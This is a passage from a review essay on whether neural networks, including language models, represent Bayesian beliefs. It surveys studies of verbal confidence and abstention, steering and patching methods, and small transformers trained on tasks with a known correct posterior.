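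Kumaran compared how well confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model committed to it or abstained. The score for correctness was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score for commitment compared committed and abstained answers in the same way. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across eight models, four sets of questions and several wordings, verbal confidence scored on average 0.16 higher for commitment than for correctness. The answer's probability predicted both about equally well.

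Verbal confidence can be a belief about correctness and still show a gap like this. Suppose a model is 90% sure on half its questions and 60% sure on the rest, is right exactly that often, and abstains whenever it is 60% sure. Its confidence scores 1 for predicting commitment, because it determines whether the model abstains. It scores only 0.7 for predicting correctness, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right. The gap is 0.3, even though the model's beliefs are as accurate as they could be.

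Kumaran removed the part of verbal confidence that the answer's probability could explain and tested what remained. In the models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder had a median score of 0.64 for predicting commitment and 0.49 for predicting correctness. So part of these models' reported confidence helps predict whether they will stand by an answer, but not whether the answer is right. This conclusion depends on the answer's probability capturing most of the model's evidence. That probability is a poorer measure for models that reason at length before answering, because their uncertainty is spread over the reasoning.

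Kumaran also examined the activity of Gemma 4 31B immediately after it had answered, before it had been told that it could abstain. A probe predicted whether it would later abstain with a score of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.01. This is consistent with two separate signals, but any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and a weak probe's direction is likely to be noisy.

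Kumaran steered along two other directions, one for verbal confidence and one for the answer's probability, both taken from activity recorded before the model was told about abstaining. This avoids the main weakness of the direction in the March study. The two directions overlapped, with cosines between 0.35 and 0.48 at the relevant layers, so Kumaran subtracted from each the part it shared with the other. Steering towards low confidence along what remained of the verbal confidence direction made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. Steering along what remained of the probability direction also changed how often the model abstained.

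### Which belief was found?

At least two partly separate internal signals seem to influence whether these models give an answer. One is related to the evidence for the answer. The other might be a belief that the answer is right, or a readiness to commit to it that produces reports of confidence when someone asks.

We can't decide between these from the weak link with correctness, because beliefs can be false. A model that consistently overestimated its knowledge of sport would report high confidence in its answers about sport, commit to them, and often be wrong. Its confidence would be a better predictor of its behaviour than of whether its answers were correct, but it would still be a belief. The combiner who underestimated the scatter of the targets in the hidden-target game was in a similar position.

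Changing the stakes while steering would be a better test. Suppose a model is 60% confident and steering raises this to 75%. If the direction represents belief, the model should now answer when the instructions require 70% confidence, but still abstain when they require 90%. It should also accept bets it would have refused before, and be less likely to check its answer. If the direction represents readiness to commit, the model might answer even at a threshold of 90%, without changing its bets. Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold and steered the model, but in separate phases.

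Even a positive result would concern only the model's belief about one answer. A model could have suitable confidence in its choice without keeping separate probabilities for the other three answers, much as a monkey might feel unsure about a picture without estimating what else it could have been.

### Steering along a curve

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the correct distribution is known. The researchers gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, a series of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the bell curve. The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. As the mean changed, the model's internal activity moved along a smooth curve.

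When the series switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model's predictions first became more spread out. Their mean soon settled at the new value, but their spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal. We would expect a system that tracks its uncertainty to become less certain after an unexpected change.

The researchers then tried to give the model a mean of 500 by steering it halfway from 300 to 700. When they moved its activity in a straight line, the mean of its predictions changed as intended, but the variance became much too large. When they followed the curve, the mean changed and the variance stayed close to the correct value. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two original distributions has a mean of 500 but an SD of about 224. An intervention meant to change one part of a belief can therefore easily change another, and a badly chosen path can make it seem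 impossible to change two quantities separately even when it is possible.

This steering took place in the last layer, whose activity the model converts almost directly into next-token probabilities. It therefore shows how the model's output is arranged but gives little evidence about whether earlier steps use a belief. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found similar effects somewhat before the last layer of a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Its activity for the seven possible answers formed a loop, with the days in order.

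A straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the loop, where the model's activity doesn't normally go. Steering along it made the model's answer jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any day. Steering along the loop from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most probable answer on the way. In tests with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the outputs stayed on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal ones when the steering followed the curve than when it followed a straight line.

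Wurgaft and colleagues also chose a series of normal-looking outputs and searched for internal activity that would produce it. The activity they found followed the curve much better than a straight line did, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other three. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the model's output. However, a day of the week is an answer to a question, not a degree of belief, so the result supports a method of intervening more than it supports the process claim.

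### States that never occur naturally

The straight-line results illustrate a general objection to steering. Steering a network strongly enough can put it in a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

One reply is to follow a curve, but the researcher has to know which quantity to vary and have examples of many of its values. That is simple for weekdays and much harder for "how sure the model is that it understood the question". Another reply is to patch in activity that did occur in some run, though perhaps never together with the rest of the network's current state.

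Using only natural states also makes it hard to separate signals that occur together. If blurred cues always go with more doubt, every natural state that contains a signal for blur also contains whatever represents doubt. Swapping one natural state for another changes both, so the experimenter can't tell which one affected behaviour. Separating them requires either an unusual input, such as a sharp cue flashed too briefly to see well, or an unnatural internal state. An unnatural state can therefore be useful, provided the change is small and the researchers check that the network otherwise behaves sensibly.

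### A direction that works by a route the network doesn't use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can produce exactly the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. For example, a network might have three units, where the first and third hold the same quantity and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect on it.

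When the quantity is 2, the units hold 2, 0 and 2, and the output is 2. We then patch in a run where the quantity was 6, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Their sum was 6 in that run and is 2 in this one, so the patch adds 4 in total, 2 to each unit. The units now hold 4, 2 and 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The network responds as if the quantity were 6, but only because the patch activated the second unit, which is dormant in normal use. The third unit, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

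In this example, patching the first two units separately reveals the problem, because neither patch has any effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the largest effect on the output. A direction found by subtracting two averages is safer, because a unit that is always zero has the same average in both groups, so the subtraction removes it. This reasoning applies to the steering in the March study, but less well to the June study, which took its directions from the moment after Gemma 4 had answered and added them later, as the model was about to decide whether to abstain.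 A unit that varied when the directions were taken could be dormant when they were added.

### When the translation does the work

The other objection concerns how researchers match a network to an algorithm. They write down an algorithm with named quantities, such as a prior variance and a cue variance, and find a translation between those quantities and the network's internal states. If changing a state always has the effect the algorithm predicts, they conclude that the network carries out the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be. They also achieved a perfect match on a grammatical task with language models that had random connections and couldn't do the task.

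The translator can make the look-up player pass as a combiner in the same way. When we ask it to raise his prior variance to 12, it identifies the cue on the screen, computes the ideal weight, and sets his number to 0.92 if the cue is sharp or 0.75 if it is blurred. He then responds just as the combiner would after the same change of belief. But the translator did the Bayesian calculation, as an overly powerful decoder might when it reads an answer from brain activity.

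Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which are too simple to do much calculation. But the loops and curves in real models suggest that some quantities have no adequate linear translation, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. A translation can be curved and still be constrained, which partly answers their objection. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted smooth curves to the model's normal activity before they steered it, so they could not have adjusted the curves to make the steering succeed.

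Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the best way to approach such questions is to ask how well an explanation generalizes and what it predicts. Researchers could choose the translation using two kinds of cue, then test it unchanged on a third or with new penalties. They could also repeat the procedure on an untrained network. If the untrained network matches the algorithm equally well, the match is not evidence of what the trained one has learned.

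## Networks trained on problems with a known correct belief

The strictest tests for beliefs use small artificial networks. Researchers write the program that generates the training data, so they can calculate the correct posterior for any input. When people are tested, they may nearly always have learned the right responses earlier in life. Researchers can rule this out for a network because they know all the data it has received. They can also change any number inside the network and compare the network with an untrained copy.

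### What counts as no feedback

To test a network without feedback, researchers must freeze its weights (the connection strengths that training adjusts) and keep the correct answers to earlier test questions out of its input.

The second condition is easy to overlook because a network can learn from its input without changing its weights. Suppose researchers describe 50 rounds of the hidden-target game to a language model, all with a new and very blurred cue, and give the target's true position at the end of each round. The model could compare the earlier cues with their targets and reach the ideal weight of 0.2 by round 50, much as the look-up player does by correcting his number. A researcher who looked only at the last few rounds could easily mistake this *in-context learning* for transfer. A prompt without feedback could describe the new cue, or list target positions without cues, but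 it couldn't pair the new cue with targets.

Another difficulty is that feedback never stops completely for networks that predict sequences. The correct answer to each prediction is the next symbol, which then becomes part of the input for the following prediction. Researchers can still hide the process that produces the symbols, or keep one kind of prediction out of both the training data and the test sequence.

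### Trained on right answers alone

Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research, such as combining two cues or deciding whether two signals have the same cause. The training used only true values and correct labels, not posteriors, but the networks came close to ideal performance on all nine tasks.

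Each cue reached the network as spikes from simulated sensory neurons, and a more reliable cue produced more spikes. In one experiment, Orhan and Ma trained a network on just 50 examples, in which the two cues were always equally reliable. A network that always gave each cue a weight of one half would have done perfectly well in training. They then tested the network on 25 combinations of reliability, including some where one cue was five times as reliable as the other. The network gave more weight to the more reliable cue, and its error was only about 11% above the ideal.

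A network that had learned to average spikes would handle unequal cues correctly without encountering them in training. Suppose one cue produces 25 spikes centred on a value of 10, and the other produces 5 spikes centred on 16. The average over all 30 spikes is 11, which gives the first cue a weight of 25/30, or 0.83. This is the ideal weight because the variance of each cue falls in proportion to its number of spikes. Orhan and Ma similarly attribute the transfer partly to the form of the problem, since the ideal answer stays the same when both cues get stronger together, and partly to how such networks tend to behave outside their training conditions. As with the brain mechanism that Ernst and Banks proposed, it is debatable whether the number of spikes represents reliability or just produces the correct weights.

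A second experiment tested whether the networks encoded uncertainty even when their task didn't require it. A network can combine two cues by outputting only the posterior mean, but combining that result with a third cue also requires the variance. If the first two cues each have a variance of 1, their average has a variance of 0.5 and should get a weight of 2/3 against a third cue with a variance of 1. If they each have a variance of 4, their average has a variance of 2 and should get a weight of 1/3. Orhan and Ma froze the inner layer of a network trained on two cues, added a third cue, and trained only the rest of the network. It performed almost ideally, so the frozen layer must have preserved most of the information about variance.

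The new layers learned from feedback how to extract the information, so this result is evidence that the information was available, but not that the first network used it. Orhan and Ma expect many networks to preserve such information whether or not the task requires it.

The networks had to be retrained from scratch if the number of distractors in a visual search or the length of a delay in a memory task changed, whereas people cope with such changes easily.

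### Beliefs as points in a triangle

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs that change with each new piece of evidence. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by a hidden process.

For example, imagine a machine with two hidden settings, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in setting A and 0.2 in setting B, and otherwise prints a 0. After each symbol, it switches settings with probability 0.1. Let b be the probability that an ideal observer gives to setting A. When a 1 appears, Bayes' rule changes b to

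r = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

and allowing for a possible switch changes r to

0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

The observer starts with b at 0.5. If the machine prints a 1, Bayes' rule raises b to 0.8, and the possible switch then lowers it to 0.74. A second 1 would raise b to 0.84, while a 0 would lower it to 0.43. The same two symbols in the opposite order, 0 then 1, lead to 0.57. The later symbol counts for more because the machine has had less time to switch since printing it.

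A belief about two settings is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Shai and colleagues used a three-setting process called Mess3, for which the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on the process's output without showing it the settings, then fitted a linear probe from the 64 numbers in the network's last layer to the three ideal probabilities. The decoded beliefs formed almost the same fractal, even when the researchers fitted the probe to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe alone could not have created the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

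Finding a network's beliefs doesn't always add much to knowing that it predicts well. In the two-setting machine, the ideal probability of a 1 is 0.2 + 0.6b, so anyone could calculate b from a good predictor's output. A more informative test needs different beliefs that lead to the same prediction. Shai and colleagues describe a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0, 1 knows that a random digit comes next. If she sees 1, 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the probability that the next digit is 1 is one half, but her beliefs about the following digit differ. It is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second.

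A transformer has access to the whole sequence at every step, so it could leave this difference out of its activity until it affected the next prediction. But in a related process, where every third digit depends on the two random digits before it, the network's activity did reflect such differences. The arrangement of that activity matched the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for next-digit predictions. This is good evidence that training a network to predict the next symbol can lead it to record more than that prediction requires. Like all decoding results, it doesn't show whether the network uses that record.

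A network may also arrive at these beliefs differently from an ideal observer. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate layers form fractals related to the ideal beliefs but distinct from them. They traced the difference to constraints in how transformers work.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

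Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks with a known posterior and too many possible versions for a network to memorise. In one task, a secret code pairs 20 symbols one-to-one with 20 replacements. Each sequence uses a new code, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network practically never sees the same one twice. The sequence reveals its code one pair at a time. After 16 pairs, the next new symbol has four equally probable replacements, an uncertainty of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

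A second task uses a hidden process with five states. It resembles the two-setting machine, except that every sequence has new rules, which appear at the start. In a third task, the network receives a list of pairs and must then output the partner of one item.

The researchers compared four network designs. A transformer can pick out information from any earlier point in its input. An LSTM keeps a running memory, which it updates after each symbol. Mamba also keeps a running memory but is more flexible in selecting what goes into it. An MLP takes in the whole sequence at once and has no memory or way to select information. For the first two tasks, the table gives the average difference between the network's uncertainty and the correct uncertainty. For the third, it gives the share of correct answers.

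| Design | Secret code (error in bits) | Hidden process (error in bits) | Recalling pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

All the designs with a memory or a way to select did well on the secret code. This task is easier than it seems, because a network only has to keep track of which symbols have already appeared as answers and spread its probability evenly over the rest, without a probability for each possible code. The hidden process is harder because the correct belief shifts with every symbol, and the LSTM did no better on it than the MLP.

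A transformer tuned for the hidden process had an error of less than 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training. Its error rose to only 0.013 bits at 30 symbols and 0.029 at 50. A version trained without attention (the mechanism that selects earlier information) in its last two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols, but 0.56 at 30 and 1.79 at 50. The maximum possible uncertainty over five options is 2.32 bits. The two networks therefore looked almost equally Bayesian at the training length but behaved very differently on longer sequences.

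Agarwal and colleagues say their claim is about the function the network computes from input to output, so it is mainly an as-if claim, although a very precise one. They also removed parts of the networks. In the code task, removing any one layer made the error more than ten times as large, which shows that every layer matters but not that any of them represents a belief.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, accepts these results as evidence that small networks can closely approximate Bayesian prediction, but argues that matching a posterior doesn't show whether a system uses it. In Wu's example, a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each question is either 0 or 1. The correct answer is the same digit if the switch is off and the other digit if it is on, so seeing one question with its correct answer reveals the switch's position. Two systems see such a pair,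 update the probability that the switch is on, and report that probability perfectly. One uses it to answer the next question. The other always repeats the question, so it is wrong whenever the switch is on.

Wu is mainly interested in how a learner acquires the idea of a cause, a problem from David Hume that is much broader than the process claim. But the example shows that a process claim has to specify a behaviour. The second system uses the state that stands for its belief to make reports, but not to answer questions. No number of accurate reports would reveal this, so an experimenter would also have to ask the questions, or change the stored probability and see which responses changed.

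### A hidden cause in a new context

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) changed the stored belief in networks small enough to examine completely. They trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. The training sequences consisted of groups of three symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. The cause was positive or negative with equal probability, and each effect matched it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each of the three contexts had its own symbols.

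When both effects come first, an ideal reasoner can infer the cause from them. Suppose the cause is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each effect matches it 80% of the time. One positive effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is positive. A second positive effect multiplies the odds by 4, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second effect is negative, the odds return to even.

In one context, the researchers withheld all training on the cause when it came after both effects. The networks could learn what each effect meant there, but they could learn how to combine two effects only from the other contexts. This is a transfer test without feedback. The networks generalised, though not perfectly. After one effect, their odds in the held-out context were about right. After two matching effects, the odds rose further but fell short of the Bayesian value. (The researchers kept the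 version of each network whose predictions on validation data were closest to the Bayesian ones, which may have favoured versions that generalised well.)

The networks encoded which cause the evidence favoured separately from how strongly it did so. One direction in the activity had three typical values, for evidence favouring a positive cause, evidence favouring a negative cause, and evidence that cancelled out. It did not distinguish one positive effect from two. A later step added the strength of the evidence by dividing the activity by its overall size. The activity was smaller after two effects than after one, so this division made the final odds more extreme after two. In the held-out context the activity shrank less than it should have, which explains why the odds were too low.

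The researchers then pushed the activity along the belief direction after a single effect and measured the network's predictions for the cause and the other effect. Bayes' rule links these two predictions. If the effects match the cause 80% of the time and the network gives a positive cause a probability of 0.9, it should give a positive second effect a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The two predictions moved together almost as the rule requires, most accurately in the context with the strongest link between cause and effect.

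This is strong evidence, because the researchers could calculate in advance how much each prediction should change. Some of the states they produced resembled ones from training, when the networks had learned the two predictions separately, so pushes of unusual size are the harder test. The process claim still fits these networks well. They have a state that stands for the direction of the evidence, use it for two different predictions, and apply the same method in a context where they weren't trained to use it.

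### Making the ideal reasoner's mistakes

A network that has learned to reason from a particular prior should make specific mistakes when that prior is wrong. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, used this idea to make numerical predictions about transformers before testing them. They compared the transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows what kind of source produced the training sequences but not the details of the current source. They measured extra loss in bits per symbol, relative to a predictor that knows every detail of the current source. One extra bit means giving the actual next symbol, on average, half the probability that the fully informed predictor gives it.

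In one kind of source, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently. A predictor that uses this independence has far less to learn about each new source. For the first test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so that the two values were no longer independent. The Bayesian predictor always assumes the values are independent, so more evidence doesn't correct its mistake. They calculated that the Bayesian predictor's extra loss would settle at about 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the extra loss on the same sequences was 2.309 bits for the transformer and 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor.

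In the second test, the rules for one or both values changed partway through. For a Bayesian predictor, the extra loss from changing both should be twice that from changing one, or 0.345 bits at the point measured. The transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits. This is weaker evidence of Bayesian reasoning in particular, because any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubling.

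The third test comes closest to removing feedback. The weights were frozen in all four tests, but the sequences kept revealing what came next. The third test covered only moments when the current symbol had just appeared for the first time, so the sequence had never shown what follows it. In some sources, the same symbols tend to follow every symbol, so what followed the other symbols is useful evidence. Transformers trained on these sources used that evidence and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Transformers trained on sources without this pattern made almost uniform predictions, as they should. A simpler predictor that only counted symbols did much worse than the Bayesian one on some of the sources with the pattern.

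The last test concerned copying, which means expecting a symbol to be followed by whatever followed it last time. Copying should improve predictions only for some sources. In one such source, the Bayesian predictor gained 0.262 bits from copying and the transformer gained 0.263.

Despite these close matches, Feder and Urbanke write, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." Their simplest source, a biased coin, shows why. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four tosses. If every bias was equally probable beforehand, the ideal probability of another head is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 0.67. If the coin could only have had a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, the ideal probability is 0.76. A network trained on either kind of coin could count heads and tails and learn which prediction goes with each pair of counts. The counts contain all the evidence relevant to the posterior,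 but the prior would exist only in that learned mapping. Such a network could match the Bayesian predictor exactly and still need retraining if the prior changed.

### The untrained copy

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) set a stricter standard for claims about internal states. Fifteen small transformers learned to predict symbols from a process with four hidden states, and all came very close to the ideal predictor. X grouped each network's activity into four clusters, one per state, and checked whether the activity moved between clusters as often as the process moved between states. X also patched in activity from another sequence. If the clusters affect the network's predictions, a patch from a different cluster should change those predictions more than a patch from the same cluster.

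The transformers' problems had three levels of difficulty, depending on how clearly the symbols revealed the state. X repeated the decoding and the clustering on untrained networks of the same design. In the table, a lower error is better, and a larger swap effect means the clusters matter more.

| Measure | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in decoded beliefs, trained | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
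| Error in decoded beliefs, untrained | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Error in movement between states, trained | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Error in movement between states, untrained | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Error in movement between states, random labels | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Extra effect of swapping in a different cluster | 0.227 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

A linear probe could read the ideal beliefs from the untrained networks about as well as from the trained ones. An untrained transformer still passes on information about its input symbols, and in these processes the last four symbols are enough to reconstruct most of the belief. Finding beliefs with a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned them, unless the probe does worse on an untrained copy. This objection applies less to Shai and colleagues' fractal, because it emerged during training.

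Training clearly improved the match with the real movement between states only at medium difficulty, where the swaps also had a specific effect. At the hard level, the four clusters meant almost nothing. Those networks may still have had beliefs, because when the symbols reveal little, an ideal observer is rarely close to certain of any state, so her beliefs would not fall into four separate groups either. X similarly concludes that a smoother representation could explain the result.

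### Good orbits, bad physics

The tests described so far were close to the tasks the networks were trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network carries over to a different task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

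Isaac Newton's theory explains such orbits with a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of systems and got a different meaningless formula each time, one of which depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

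The comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it does. The positions may therefore not be enough to calculate the force. But a planet's mass doesn't change along its orbit, so this can't easily explain the poor predictions within a single solar system.

Vafa and colleagues found similar failures in simpler settings. They trained networks on legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained them briefly on new questions whose answers depended only on the position of the pieces. A network that represented games by their positions should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, but these networks often gave different answers. Further tests suggested that they tended to group positions with the same legal next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. When the researchers trained a network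 to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged and so didn't matter for predicting them.

This result could be consistent with the network that kept beliefs apart even when they led to the same next digit, because the two studies used different processes and tests. Shai and colleagues looked for a distinction in a trained network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on the distinction when learning something new. A distinction could be present in the activity without having much influence on later learning. The results also don't contradict the theorem that general agents contain world models, because that theorem applies to agents that succeed at many multi-step goals, not to a network that only predicts what comes next.

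### A little training or none

Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as something that learns a new function from data, either by changing its weights or by using examples in its prompt. They therefore test a way of learning, whereas a transfer test without feedback tests a policy that already exists.

The two can give different results for the same network. Further training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error, which may produce a shortcut that bypasses a belief the network already had and used. Failure after some training therefore doesn't show that the belief was missing. Success is also ambiguous, because the new training could have created the ability. It helps to compare the network with an untrained one that receives the same examples, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello. The transformer already trained on the game was no better than the untrained one at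 giving the same answer to games with the same position, and it was worse at giving different answers to games with different positions.

A test with no further training avoids these problems, but it can only use the kinds of output the network already produces. The orbit network outputs positions, so researchers can't get a force from it without training it to produce one. They could instead change the physics and still have the network predict positions. If they made the sun heavier partway through a sequence, a network that used Newton's law should adjust its prediction of the whole future orbit after seeing a few new positions, while one that relied on familiar orbit shapes might take much longer. The new positions would give either network feedback, so how quickly it adjusted would matter more than whether it eventually did.

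Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks recover the state of the world. In Othello the moves determine the board completely, so that test doesn't measure how well a network represents uncertainty. A network could fail to track the board and still judge well how unsure it should be in another task, or the reverse.

### From small networks to large ones

Training a small network only to predict the next symbol can produce internal states that carry the correct belief, and in Mohammadpour and Franke's networks those states affect several predictions in the right proportions. The old argument that a system trained only to predict has no reason to represent anything else is therefore wrong as a general claim. But the same kind of training can also produce near-perfect prediction without knowledge that carries over to new tasks, so we cannot assume either outcome for a large language model.

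The most obvious difference is size. Feder and Urbanke's largest networks had 26 million adjustable numbers, and large language models have many thousands of times more. The extra size could help or hurt. In their experiments, larger networks with more training came closer to the Bayesian predictor when the structure of the source was hidden. But a larger network also has more room to store special cases, which in a tiny network would compete for space with a general method.

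The training data may matter more. In these experiments, every sequence comes from a fresh source of a known kind, so the network has a single ideal predictor to approximate, but nobody can write down the prior over everything people might write. Feder and Urbanke expect the match with Bayesian prediction to fail when the training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because then there is no ideal predictor. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results don't transfer directly to large models, and X makes no claim about them.

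The methods carry over to large models better than the findings do. Researchers can give a large model a task with a known posterior, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with flight recommendations, and compare the model with a copy that lacks the relevant training. They can also look for errors that a particular prior would produce, and Feder and Urbanke suggest several for language models. On text unlike anything in its training data, a model should keep making the same kind of mistake however long the prompt gets. After an abrupt change of subject or style, it should adapt only as fast as a reasoner who assumes that the source never changes.
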